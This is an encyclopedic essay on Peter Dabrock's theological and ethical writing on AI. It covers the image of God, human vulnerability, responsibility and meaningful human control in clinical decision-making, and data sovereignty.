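# Peter Dabrock on artificial intelligence, the human being and transhumanism

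## Who Peter Dabrock is and what the debate is about

Peter Dabrock (born 1964) is a German Protestant theologian who writes on the ethics of medicine, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Since 2010 he has been professor of systematic theology, with a focus on ethics, at the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). From 2016 to 2020 he chaired the German Ethics Council, an independent body of experts that advises on ethical questions in science, medicine and law. On AI, Dabrock has written about what distinguishes human beings from machines and who is responsible for decisions in which software played a part. He is rather impatient with transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities and lifespan through technology, because he thinks there are more pressing problems.

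### A bioethicist among engineers

Dabrock came to AI from bioethics. *Dabrock, Peter 1964-*, his entry in IxTheo, a catalogue of theological literature, lists twelve works under the keyword "bioethics" and two under "artificial intelligence". Other keywords include embryonic research, genome editing and brain death. Disputes over such topics depend on what a human being is and when a human life deserves protection, so Dabrock was already familiar with the question of what a human being is when it came up again in connection with machines.

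Dabrock joined the German Ethics Council in 2012. The federal government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, each propose half of its 26 members. A newly appointed council elected him chair at its first meeting in Berlin on 28 April 2016, according to FAU's *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock elected chairperson of the German Ethics Council* (2016). The council published its opinion on AI, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine"), in 2023, about three years after Dabrock left. Its reasoning is that of the later members, even where they agree with him.

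His other offices are closer to engineering and industry. In 2017, the German Academy of Science and Engineering (acatech) announced him as one of 26 new members (acatech, 2017). According to EmpkinS's *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock has earned the Medal of Merit*, he was the first theologian to become a full member, and the academy elected him to its presidium in 2022. His work there also covers subjects other than AI. FAU's *Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock* lists him as co-chair of an acatech working group on whether Germany should produce its electricity centrally or in many small plants.

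Dabrock is one of the principal investigators at EmpkinS, a research centre. Its scientists develop sensors that observe patients by radar, radio and camera without touching them, and use AI to interpret the signals for diagnosis and therapy. He also belongs to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. The member list of its *WG 3*, the working group for IT security, privacy, law and ethics, includes him alongside people from IBM, security firms and the Federal Office for Information Security.

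FAU still listed Dabrock as holder of the Erlangen chair in October 2025, with EmpkinS among the chair's projects, and he was on acatech's executive board in March 2026. An undated FAU profile that was online in April 2024 also lists him on the AI ethics advisory panel of the software company SAP, though he may no longer hold that seat. SAP sells AI products, so the seat is relevant to his recommendation to shape the technology rather than forbid it.

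### The 2022 essay and its title

Dabrock's main theological text on AI is *Prüft aber alles und das Gute behaltet!* (2022), a sixteen-page essay in the *Theologische Literaturzeitung*, a German review journal for theology. In the subtitle, he describes the essay as "theological and ethical" remarks on artificial intelligence. Librarians filed it under both ethics and fundamental theology, which examines the grounds for theology's claims.

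The journal supplies the full text only under licence. Readers without one depend largely on *Theologische Positionen zu Transhumanismus und KI* (2023), a survey of the German-language debate by the Heidelberg theologian van Oorschot, which quotes or cites five of the text's sixteen pages. Van Oorschot selected the quotations while arguing that theologians who discuss AI are often discussing their own picture of the human being. The quoted sentences are pointed and appear without the steps that led to them, so they are good evidence of Dabrock's conclusions but weaker evidence of his reasoning.

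The main title is a Bible verse, "test everything, keep what is good", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians (5:21). Just before it, Paul tells the congregation not to despise prophecy. Some members evidently claimed to speak under divine inspiration, and Paul wants the others to listen, examine what they hear and keep what is good, rather than silence the speakers or believe every word. Applied to AI, the verse rules out rejecting or welcoming the technology as a whole, since either would skip the testing.

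A title alone is weak evidence of an attitude, but Dabrock took the same position a year later in a statement on ChatGPT and similar systems for Plattform Lernende Systeme, published in German as *Warum eine verantwortliche Gestaltung von Sprachmodellen nottut* (2023). In the English version, *Why a responsible design of language models is needed*, he writes that life paints "mostly gray on gray" and that society should neither demonise language models nor ban them in general. He adds that people are responsible for what they leave undone as well as for what they do, so a blanket refusal is also a choice that needs defending.

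The statement outlines the testing. Dabrock first asks whether a system harms everyone or certain groups, whether the damage is permanent or mild, and whether it is material. He then asks whether a system such as a language model is objectionable more or less regardless of its use, or becomes dangerous only in a particular setting, for example when it issues a medical diagnosis automatically.

Dabrock thinks developers should reduce biased attitudes in a model as far as they can, but should not try to erase them completely. They will never remove them all, he says, because biases also express attitudes to life. He demands repeated checks on whether a given bias is compatible with human dignity and human rights, and whether it encourages discrimination. He also worries about a new inequality, in which wealthier people keep reading texts by human authors while people with less money and education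 get texts generated by ChatGPT. He thinks better schooling and quick adaptation could prevent this, so he does not call for a ban on these grounds either.

In the essay Dabrock uses the English phrase "moving target" for AI. Van Oorschot borrows it to say that the terms in this field are blurred and keep developing, and that the subject matter shifts with them. It is hard to tell from two words whether Dabrock meant exactly this, but the 2023 statement suggests a similar view. There he makes the ethical assessment of language models depend on how one expects the technology to develop and on how deeply an application intervenes in people's lives, so any such assessment will eventually be out of date. The essay appeared in a summer issue of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its remarks on what machines can do were written before most of the public had used a language model.

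### Other writings and talks

Most of what Dabrock has published on AI since then concerns medicine, and he wrote nearly all of it with others. The subjects include FAU's projects on AI in clinical decisions, on care after kidney transplants and on patients' control over their data. He is often listed last, the position medical journals usually give to the head of a research group. He put his name to every sentence in these papers, but he may not have written each one himself. FAU's publication list for him runs into 2026 and includes papers from 2025 on patient-centred AI and on whether AI systems count as actors in health care.

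Shorter pieces and talks, where he more often speaks alone, are fewer. The main ones on AI and related technology from 2021 to 2024 are these:

- 2021: closing speech at a Plattform Lernende Systeme conference, on whether ethics is a brake on AI or a condition of its success.
- 2021: a contribution on "criticality", the grading of AI systems by the danger they pose in a given use, and on the difficulty of applying that idea in practice.
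- 2022: a book chapter on public theology and the ethics of AI in health care.
- 2023: "So lässt sich ChatGPT verantworten", an article on the deception and misuse that ChatGPT makes possible, with a proposal for responsible use.
- 2023: the statement on language models for Plattform Lernende Systeme.
- 2023: "Noch lange nicht fertig" ("far from finished"), an article with Florian Höhne in the Protestant magazine *zeitzeichen*, on what AI means for religion.
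- 2024: "Towards a smart glasses society?", an article with Max Tretter and Michael Hahn on devices that add digital content to what the wearer sees.

Dabrock gives many interviews, but those from 2021 and 2022 deal overwhelmingly with the pandemic, and after that with assisted suicide and the war in Ukraine, so they are of little help on AI.

### The terms of the debate

Many theologians began writing about AI around 2020. Van Oorschot searched the IxTheo catalogue for AI and transhumanism and found almost 300 publications from three years. The survey sorts the German-language part of the debate into eleven recurring themes, including machines that resemble humans, humans who resemble machines, and the end of freedom or of responsible action. The most extreme are the abolition of death and the singularity, the imagined point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for humans to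 follow or steer. These texts use "AI" for anything from software that regulates itself in some respect to a machine that is autonomous in the strict sense, which partly explains why the writers so often talk past one another.

Transhumanists want to improve human beings by technical means. An example is a brain implant that improves a healthy person's memory, whereas a doctor would use a similar device only to restore memory damaged by illness. In some versions of transhumanism, the improvement has no upper limit and includes defeating ageing and death. The human being remains the one who benefits, at least at the start.

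Technological posthumanists expect machines to succeed or replace human beings, and some of them look forward to it. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a future in *Mind Children* (1988), where intelligent machines inherit the world from the people who built them. According to a text from the Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Digitale Aufruestung*, an earlier wave of authors hoped to overcome the physical, mental and moral shortcomings of human beings step by step, while a more recent wave sees the future in replacing human beings with technology they made themselves. But even the earlier authors thought that a technical civilisation would eventually take over from the human one and direct evolution from then on. The line between improving human beings and replacing them is therefore less firm than the definitions suggest. Van Oorschot finds that theologians also tend to merge the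 debates about AI and transhumanism, because they ask the same question about the human being in both.

Critical posthumanism, which shares little with this except the name, is a school of cultural theory whose authors doubt that sharp lines between human, animal and machine were ever well founded. An early example is Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), in which she uses the figure of the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to attack the habit of sorting the world into natural and artificial. Her argument doesn't depend on superintelligent machines or forecasts. It challenges a theologian like Dabrock at a different point, because anyone who wants to say what separates humans from machines has to assume that the line can be drawn.

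Christian authors commonly draw it with the help of the image of God (in Latin *imago Dei*). The expression comes from Genesis 1:26–27, where God creates human beings in God's own image, and Christian accounts of human dignity rest on it. Theologians have long disagreed about what the image consists in. Many in earlier centuries located it in reason, which is risky once machines begin to do well at tasks that call for reasoning. Others understand it as a relationship. A recent Christian paper, *What does it mean to be human in a world of technology*, describes human beings as essentially related to God and uniquely called by God, and stresses that they have bodies. On this kind of view, a patient with advanced dementia bears the image as fully as a professor of logic does, because God's relation to a person does not depend on what the person can do.

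### Speaking to people who do not share the faith

An argument from Genesis carries no authority for the large part of German society that does not believe in God. A Protestant ethicist who sits on public bodies therefore also needs reasons that others can examine without first accepting the creed. Giving such reasons in debates about law, medicine or technology is usually called public theology. The standard example is the image of God, which inside the church is a statement about creation. In a hearing on AI, the same theologian will speak of human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution declares inviolable, and an atheist can agree or object on that basis.

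FAU's description of the work at Dabrock's chair fits this programme. Ethics there means finding the normative questions in a subject, analysing what they presuppose and what follows from them, setting criteria for cases of conflict and advising the people who have to decide. None of these tasks requires faith, although the university also calls the chair's approach "foundational-theological". Dabrock's own texts also vary in how theological they are, depending on the audience. The essay for fellow theologians has a verse from Paul as its title. The statement on language models, written for a network of engineers and lawyers, does not mention God or the Bible, and its standards are dignity, human rights and the avoidance of discrimination.

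Other theologians have questioned whether the translation works. One reply to Dabrock from the earlier bioethics debate, listed in IxTheo, concerns the "problems in rendering Christian anthropology accessible" to people outside the faith. A Lutheran author responded to him by defending the "indispensability of theological adscription in biomedicine", roughly the idea that medicine cannot do without a status that theology ascribes to human life. If the argument from dignity convinces believers and unbelievers equally, it is unclear what theology contributed, and if it convinces only believers, a parliament has little reason to listen. Defenders of public theology usually reply that faith can teach people to notice a value and give them the stamina to defend it, even when the public justification rests on other grounds.

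Dabrock treats pluralism as more than an obstacle to getting a hearing. In a passage of the 2022 essay that van Oorschot quotes, he speaks of modern society's "reasonably tolerable pluralism" and is concerned for a common life that is also compatible with religion. He also recognizes that the church now matters less in this society, and his later article "Imagine the church speaks and nobody wants to hear it" discusses how it should speak in public in that situation.

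## What separates humans from machines, and the image of God

Dabrock developed much of his view of the human being before he wrote about AI, in texts on synthetic biology (the attempt to design organisms as engineers design devices) and on patients who can no longer speak for themselves. FAU's *Bibliographie Prof. Dr. Peter Dabrock* (2024) also lists a 2019 text on genome research and AI, "Schafft der Mensch sich ab?", roughly "Are humans abolishing themselves?". One premise from the older texts concerns what it means to make something.

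### Creating and making

In May 2010 the American biologist Craig Venter and his team presented a bacterium that ran on a genome they had synthesized chemically. Newspapers wrote that researchers were creating life. Braun, Fernau and Dabrock (2018), in *Images of synthetic life*, examined media reports on synthetic biology and found this claim particularly often in 2010 and 2011. Journalists also called scientists creators and described their work as playing God. Braun, Fernau and Dabrock note that in the Bible creating is originally something only God does, but journalists seldom discussed this meaning. They think the word still had an effect, because it suggests that human technical power has changed fundamentally and that the distinctions between living and non-living, natural and artificial, are breaking down.

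Dabrock had already asked in the title of a 2009 article whether synthetic biologists play God. A later article, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation, draws on the 2009 article for its answer and is most likely the one he wrote with his colleague Jens Ried in 2010. According to this answer, God's creating, as Genesis 1 and later doctrine describe it, has no analogy in anything humans do, however advanced their technology. God creates out of nothing, while a biologist starts from existing cells and chemicals. The developers of a language model likewise need chips, electricity and many texts by human authors. If that is right, nobody can play God in the strict sense, and both the accusation and the boast of doing so lose their literal meaning.

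The accusation of playing God has other meanings, though. *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics* (2024), a literature review, lists trespass on God's domain, a lack of awe and humility, and the idea that natural kinds correspond to God's purposes. It also reports the criticism that people who speak of playing God often don't state their moral principle. Dabrock's argument answers the charge of trespass at most, because a scientist who cannot create from nothing can still be arrogant. He seems to have seen this, since the subtitle of a 2011 article he wrote with Ried places synthetic biology "between Genesis and hubris".

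The main title of that article, "Neither creator nor plagiarist", implies that human makers do more than copy nature but are not small gods. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* (2020) reports that some theologians go further and hold that God created humans as co-creators, so they have no problem with genetic engineering as such. Dabrock's premise fits badly with the term "co-creator", which implies that humans do the same kind of thing as God. He leaves room for building AI but gives no reason to regard it as a second creation.

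### The body and its vulnerability

Dabrock's most informative title on what humans are is "Leibliche Vernunft" (2010), or embodied reason, which he calls a basic category of theological bioethics. German has two words for the body. *Körper* is the physical body that a doctor measures, and *Leib* is the body as a person lives in it and feels it from within. Dabrock had used the idea of *Leib* as early as 2004, in an essay on cloning and embryo testing. On such a view, people think as beings who get tired, want to be touched and will die, and their reason is not a program that happens to run in a body.

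Dabrock's subtitle also mentions consequences for the debate on speciesism. Philosophers such as Peter Singer argue that belonging to the human species is not in itself a reason to protect someone more than an animal with the same mental abilities. An ethicist who thinks of reason as embodied will hesitate to compare humans with chimpanzees or computers by mental performance alone.

Dabrock spoke about vulnerability on 27 June 2018, when he opened the Ethics Council's annual conference on human dignity and new technologies. He named genetics, brain research and AI as fields that could fundamentally change how humans see themselves. The conference took its motto from a 1789 poem in which Friedrich Schiller tells artists that the dignity of humanity is in their hands and will rise or sink with them. Schiller was thinking of reason and human greatness. Dabrock contrasted this with a later line,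 written after the terror of the French Revolution, that calls the human being in his delusion the worst of all horrors. According to the transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Des Menschen Würde in unserer Hand* (2018), he concluded that human nature and human works lie between greatness and delusion. He said that this is exactly why humans are deeply vulnerable, and that in this vulnerability their dignity is inviolable.

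In this welcome address, Dabrock moves quickly from delusion to vulnerability. Presumably he means that beings who can overreach so badly also have a lot to fear from one another. He clearly concludes, however, that dignity does not depend on human greatness. He adds that its inviolability is "asserted against all facts" and obliges people to protect it actively. He does not mention the image of God, as one would expect in front of that audience.

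The jurist Lorenz Engi makes a similar argument without theology. In *Die Würde der Verletzlichen* ("The dignity of the vulnerable"), he argues that humans come into being naturally and lead a life of their own, which makes them vulnerable in a particular way. Others violate their dignity when they ignore this fragility and treat them as objects at their disposal. Dabrock has a similar concern about data, which does not depend on how clever the software is. In a newspaper article of December 2018, he described internet companies that grind people into data points and reassemble them into predictions of behaviour, mostly for advertising, and warned that human dignity could become "granularised".

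### Three readings of the image of God

On the capacity reading, humans resemble God through an ability, traditionally the ability to reason. In its paper on AI, the Austrian Catholic youth organisation Katholische Jugend Österreich (2026) also connects a certain creative power with humans as the image of God.

Other interpreters point to the rest of the passage in Genesis, where God gives humans rule over the animals. Kings in the ancient Near East set up statues of themselves to represent their authority. On this reading, humans likewise represent God on earth and have the task of looking after it.

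On the relational reading, the image of God is a relationship in which God addresses human beings, they can answer, and they live with one another. An article on genome engineering in the American evangelical magazine Christianity Today (2017) bases human dignity on how God relates to humanity, rather than on rationality or emotion. The same passage describes humans as stewards of the world, so one can combine the readings. The dispute is over which reading provides the basis for dignity.

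Dabrock most probably holds the relational reading. He has used the vocabulary of answering for decades. His first large book, from 2000, has "answering faith" in its title. In 2004 he described Protestant fundamental theology as "responsive rationality" and called another essay "One cannot not answer", and in 2009 he wrote on the "responsive approach" of the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer. A person has to hear someone else before answering, so this vocabulary treats a person as beginning in a relation. The vulnerability he refers to in the 2018 speech is hardly an achievement, so the speech also supports the relational reading.

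But these sources are only titles and a short speech, and none defines the image of God. Embodied reason would still fit a reading of the image as a capacity, as would the volume on creativity and responsibility that Dabrock co-edited. His insistence that society should shape technology sounds like the task of caring for the world. Most likely, he combines these ideas, with dignity resting on the relation and the task following from it.

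### A patient and a proof

Two cases show why the choice between these readings matters. The first is a woman with advanced dementia who no longer recognises her children. If the image of God consists in reason, she has lost most of it. Defenders of the capacity reading can reply that she belongs to a kind of being whose nature is to reason, even if illness prevents her from doing so. But this protects her only because she is a member of the species, so her own capacity no longer matters. On the task reading, she cannot look after the world either. One can say that God gave the task to humanity as a whole, but she then appears mainly as someone others have to care for.

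On the relational reading, her illness does not end God's relation to her, and other people can still respond to her. Dabrock wrote about such patients in 2007, when Germany was arguing over living wills, in which healthy people refuse treatment in advance. His newspaper article dealt with what doctors should do if the person later has dementia and seems content. Its subtitle states that people with dementia or mental disabilities can also express their will to live, if others listen and look closely. An editor may have written the subtitle, but it fits the theme of answering because it implies that a gesture can count as an answer. In October 2020, during the pandemic, he called for a right to "visit and touch" for people in care homes.

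The other case dates from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

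For centuries philosophers treated mathematical proof as the purest exercise of reason. By that standard, if reason makes the image of God, Claude now seems to have more of it than nearly everyone alive. One can object that the machine produces proofs without understanding them. In her comments on *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, the theologian Ursula Nothelle-Wildfeuer (2026) similarly writes that a machine selects by criteria others have given it, while only a human being can decide and take a person's history into account. She may be right, but the objection doesn't show that the patient bears the image of God, since the patient can no longer weigh up a decision either.

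The capacity reading therefore fails whether the standard is high or low. A standard high enough to exclude Claude will usually exclude the patient too, while a standard of modest conversational skill would include Claude and exclude her. The ability to feel might be a better standard, since she can feel pain and a program that finds proofs may well feel nothing, but it would not single out human beings because many animals also feel pain.

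The proof is less of a problem for the task reading, because nobody acquires an office merely by being good at its duties. A brilliant lawyer does not become a judge until someone appoints her. But if believers are asked why God appointed humans, many will mention human abilities, which returns them to the capacity reading. The proof does not affect the relational reading, since God's relation to human beings never depended on who proves theorems.

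People have had to retreat from claims of human superiority before. Höhne's *Bilder des Menschlichen* (2022) begins with 10 February 1996, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a first game to the computer Deep Blue, which did some damage to the picture of the superior human brain. After chess, people could still point to mathematics. Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic bishop of Essen, wants to end this search. According to the summary of his 2026 article in Herder Korrespondenz, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus*, the decisive question is not which last exclusive ability we can still reserve for humans. Nothelle-Wildfeuer, also a Catholic writing in 2026, takes a different approach. Dabrock's 2018 speech is closer to Overbeck's position, because a dignity that rests on vulnerability does not need an ability that machines lack.

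### Why a machine could not enter the relation

The relational reading also leaves unclear why a machine should be excluded from the relation to God. If no ability earns that relation, a lack of ability cannot exclude anyone from it. A believer can reply that God chose human beings. This is consistent, but it leaves open whether God might also address a machine, and it gives people who do not believe in God no reason to accept the distinction.

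Many theologians therefore say something about what makes humans fit for the relation. Schärtl (2025), in *Anthropologie à Dieu?*, describes the human being as the one who encounters God. In his view, this disposition gives humans a special kind of empathy and lets them take the second-person perspective, which means meeting someone as a "you". A press statement from the Deutsche Bischofskonferenz (2026) quotes the encyclical on the human heart and its "capacity for relation and love". Appealing to a capacity raises the old problem again, because a patient may have little of it left and the makers of a companion robot may one day claim that their product has it. Schärtl at least does not treat the human mark as exclusive, so he has less need to defend a sharp boundary between humans and machines.

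Dabrock's premises allow a better answer based on vulnerability, though he does not put it in these words. Being addressed matters to someone who can be hurt or comforted. Developers can copy a model, switch it off and restart it, and as far as anyone knows it has no lived body in which it could be afraid. Vulnerability is also a property, but people have it without achieving anything, and dementia increases it. This answer therefore includes people with dementia, whom the other answers struggle to include. It does not separate humans from animals, so a theologian would still need to appeal to God's particular address to humans. If a machine turned out to have experiences, the answer would also weaken, and the distinction between humans and machines would need another argument.

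Human involvement in making a being cannot be enough to exclude it from bearing the image of God. A child conceived in a laboratory owes its existence partly to technicians, and hardly any theologian would deny that it bears that image. So the distinction that God creates humans while humans manufacture machines does not settle the matter, although it follows easily from the premise that divine creating has no human analogy.

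*Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike* (2021), a paper on AI and the image of God, suggests that AI might reach human-level intelligence and remain very unlike us, contrary to what people tend to imagine. A relational reading of the image of God would then best account for what is distinctive about humans. The paper's evidence was what AI struggled with at the time, and that evidence is now dated because language models have become fluent conversation partners. The main point still holds. The Riemann proof, for example, first came as 17 million lines of Lean, which no mathematician would write by hand. But being unlike humans does not make a being unfit for a relation with God, so the argument supports a difference in kind without showing that the difference matters for dignity.

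### Puzio's objection to the sharp line

Anna Puzio, a philosopher of technology who also studied Catholic theology, doubts that the line between human and machine is as sharp as these arguments assume. Apps already shape how people eat, sleep and fall in love, and pacemakers, cochlear implants and brain–computer interfaces become part of the body. In *Über-Menschen*, Puzio (2022) argues that such devices change how people understand themselves and their bodies, and that the line becomes even less clear as robots become more humanlike. She gives the example of Tony Stark, the inventor in the *Iron Man* films, who refuses to hand over his armoured suit because he and the suit are one. But she also notes that Stark is still a person in his own right without the suit.

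*Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* (2026) makes a related criticism. It argues that oppositions such as life and non-life or biology and machine are rooted in Western traditions and may limit the moral imagination. One of its authors, a Hindu, describes a worldview in which every entity, living or not, has relational value. This is particularly awkward for Christian defenders of the relational reading, because it shows that one can put relation at the centre without excluding machines.

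Dabrock has no known reply to Puzio. He would probably concede part of her case, since he said in 2018 that new technologies could change how humans understand themselves. His idea of the lived body (*Leib*) also leaves room for implants. A woman who hears her grandson through a cochlear implant is using it as part of her *Leib*, and her dignity is the same as before the operation. Puzio's examples of implants show that the boundary of the human body can move, but not that a system such as Claude, which has no lived body, belongs with humans rather than machines. Humanlike robots are the harder case, because people may come to treat them as a "you" whatever theologians conclude.

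## Freedom and responsibility when machines take part in decisions

People who treat a machine as a "you" may blame it when something goes wrong. Dabrock touches on this problem on page 643 of the 2022 essay. Van Oorschot counts him among the writers who object that non-human actors blur categories such as attribution and responsibility, but she cites the essay alongside two other works and quotes none of them. It is therefore fairly certain that Dabrock shares the concern, but less certain how he argues for it in the essay. His joint publications on AI in hospitals are much more explicit.

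Philosophers have reasons to consider machines as subjects. Van Oorschot notes that some systems produce results too complex for people to retrace, and that others have an inner structure outsiders cannot see. Systems that go on learning may also arrive at results that nobody can attribute to a human being. The machine is then the only visible candidate for blame. Dabrock is presumably worried that calling it an actor can end the search for the people who built it, bought it or relied on it.

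### Three senses of responsibility

A storm is responsible for a flood in the sense that it caused it. A hospital director is responsible for hygiene in the sense of being accountable, so others may demand compensation or a resignation. People also act responsibly when they give reasons for what they did, listen to objections and sometimes change their minds. Someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A six-year-old can break a window and explain why, but nobody expects her to pay for it. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defect that no one in the firm knew about.

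Dabrock does not deny that machines cause things. *Klinische Entscheidungsfindung mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, a short 2023 book by Samhammer, Beck and colleagues, with Dabrock as the last of ten authors, even describes the system as a "new actor" in the clinic. A doctor may follow its recommendation blindly, question it or take it to a colleague, so the system affects people differently from a laboratory value with a fixed interpretation. The phrase fits badly with the complaint in the 2022 essay, but the two are compatible if "actor" only means something that changes what people do. The book leaves open whether the system has the properties of an actor or people merely ascribe them to it.

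Samhammer and colleagues report broad agreement that the debate about machines as moral actors will hardly matter in medical practice in the near future, because the people concerned are so vulnerable. This practical reason would hold even if philosophers decided that some machines are moral agents. A sick person needs someone accountable who can put a mistake right, and giving the system legal personhood could make it harder to see who that is.

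Dabrock is not known to have said whether machines can give and answer reasons. His long-standing interest in answering, and his view that dignity does not rest on performance, suggest that he would say they cannot. The Ethics Council took that position in 2023, after his time on it. Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl summarise its opinion in *Ein Raum unendlicher Weite und Tiefe* as holding that only humans should bear final responsibility, because AI cannot, at least so far, reproduce the human capacity for morality.

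Language models make this denial harder to defend than it was in 2022, because they can explain a treatment more fluently than many tired doctors. If giving reasons means producing such an explanation, machines already do it. A defender of Dabrock's position would have to add that people also commit themselves to their reasons. A doctor who calls a drug too dangerous for a weak heart has to take that judgment into account when she treats the next patient, and it may trouble her if she was wrong.

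### From weapons to hospitals

Dabrock and his co-authors want to keep people accountable through meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the British organisation Article 36 promoted it from 2013. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that many governments preferred it to a ban because it left room for some automation. A soldier who merely presses "fire" whenever a computer tells him to does not have meaningful control. Samhammer and colleagues use a similar example, in which a person has to press a button each time a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person does not know what the target is and has no real choice.

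Beck, Gerndt and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making*, apply the idea to doctors and patients. Dabrock is the last of the four authors, and the first, Susanne Beck, is a criminal law scholar. They argue that individuals should not be held responsible where this would be unjustified, especially if they don't fully understand how the machine reached its suggestion or how good its training data were. Hospitals should therefore first organise the decision so that holding the human responsible is acceptable. This reverses the common practice of putting a human at the end of the process so that there is someone to blame.

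Beck and colleagues add that the people involved may need to feel responsible, as well as be responsible, so that standards do not slip. But a kidney specialist quoted by Samhammer and colleagues thought that doctors would keep the legal responsibility and hand over the "felt" responsibility to the program.

The 2023 book, which the chapter's four authors helped to write, describes the conditions in more detail. The person who decides must be able to reject the system's suggestion. She must also know what the system can and cannot do, and what will follow from using it in the case before her. These are versions of two conditions for moral responsibility, control and sufficient understanding, which *Artificial intelligence in health care* traces back to Aristotle. Samhammer and colleagues think users should know why they can trust a system, but do not expect them to follow each step of the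 calculation or explain the system completely.

Doctors therefore need training and the ability to interpret a result and explain it without overwhelming the patient with technical detail. They should routinely seek a second opinion when they are unsure how to interpret a recommendation. Patients should learn about the system's opacity, its unknown risks and the alternatives to using it. They make the final decision, but nobody should expect them to become experts.

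Developers have the most duties. They should involve doctors and patients from the start, check the training data for bias and supply something like a package leaflet listing the data's sources, the system's results in studies and its known weaknesses. They should also ask whether a simple, fully transparent model would do nearly as well as a neural network.

Samhammer and colleagues fear that doctors could become a *Haftungsknecht*, roughly a servant who bears the liability for everyone else. To prevent this, they propose that courts presume that manufacturers, programmers and trainers are at fault unless they prove otherwise, while a patient would have to prove a doctor's fault. This difference follows from the idea of control, since developers can examine the system and a ward doctor usually cannot. A hardship fund would pay where no one is liable.

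### A disagreement about chemotherapy

Suppose a 61-year-old violinist has had surgery for breast cancer. The hospital's system recommends chemotherapy followed by hormone treatment. Her doctor would leave out the chemotherapy because the patient has a weak heart and the doctor thinks the benefit would be small.

The doctor first has to find out why she and the system disagree. If the leaflet shows that the training data included few women with heart disease, she has a good reason to distrust the recommendation. If such women were well represented, she has to consider that the system may have detected something she missed. Suppose the leaflet doesn't settle the matter and she takes the case to the tumour board, the regular meeting where cancer specialists discuss treatments. The specialists are divided as well.

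She tells the patient about the disagreement instead of presenting only her own view. She explains how much the chemotherapy might lower the risk of the cancer coming back, what it could do to the patient's heart, and that nobody knows exactly how the system weighed the two. The patient asks about her hands. Some of the drugs can damage the nerves in the fingers, and she wants to keep playing the violin, which the system had no information about. The patient decides against chemotherapy.

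Two years later the cancer returns. The system did not cause this, since nobody followed its advice to use chemotherapy, which might not have helped anyway. The doctor is accountable for the quality of her advice and can still explain her reasons for it, but she is not at fault merely because the machine may have been right. If the developer concealed a known weakness in the system, the developer has to answer for that. The patient made the choice, but nobody should blame her for her illness.

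The case would look different if the doctor had agreed with the system only to avoid a long form and an awkward talk with the head of department. In *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, a summary Dabrock co-wrote, Braun, Hummel and colleagues (2020) see this danger and ask under what conditions clinicians can still refrain from using such systems or decide against them. In their view, whether the pressure weakens control depends partly on how strong the evidence is that the system serves the patient better than the alternatives. Even with good evidence, doctors and patients have to discuss the remaining risks themselves.

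### Freedom and data sovereignty

The violinist in this example is free because she can fit a treatment into the life she wants to lead, and she needs other people's help to do so. If she had been left alone with the printout, she would have been more independent but less free. Samhammer and colleagues understand health similarly, as including the ability to deal with illness in a self-determined way. They also expect patients to make decisions within their relationships, for example with relatives. In the 2022 essay, Dabrock worries more about how society understands freedom than about the singularity.

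The Ethics Council applied this kind of freedom to data in *Big Data und Gesundheit*, an opinion it published in November 2017 while Dabrock was its chair. The subtitle describes data sovereignty as *informationelle Freiheitsgestaltung*, roughly the shaping of one's freedom in handling information. The council was concerned with a person's power to decide what she shares with the world around her, and did not treat data about her as property from which she may exclude everyone else. She should be able to develop her personality in exchange with others, keep her privacy and intervene effectively in the flow of data that matter to her.

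A single signature on admission to hospital gives her little of this power. The violinist may be glad to let researchers use her tumour data to improve the system, because later patients would benefit, but object if a company wants the same data for advertising. She can object only if she knows about the company's plans, so Braun and colleagues want patients to be "comanagers of their data". Samhammer and colleagues mention consent that patients can adjust over time, trustees who look after data for them, and voluntary data donation.

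The idea has weak points. A person in the middle of cancer treatment may not want to manage anything, and well-educated patients will probably make more use of such rights than others. Samhammer and colleagues also admit that it is technically difficult to remove a patient's data from a system that has already learned from them, so the patient can hardly take back a decision completely. For research, they would relax the rule that data may be used only for a purpose fixed in advance, because AI is useful for finding patterns nobody was looking for. This would benefit researchers, but whether it would give patients more freedom depends on how well the other safeguards work.

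The opinion was the work of the whole council, but Dabrock has kept to its concept of data sovereignty since. Van Oorschot writes that Dabrock calls for it, and FAU lists a project on it, DABIGO, at his chair.

### When people defer to the machine

Critics doubt the assumption behind all of this, that the doctor really makes up her own mind. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged a diagnostic score of about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the doctors given unaltered recommendations. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included checking its output. The experiment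 was small and used only written cases, but it suggests that training, one of the main demands in Dabrock's joint work, is not enough.

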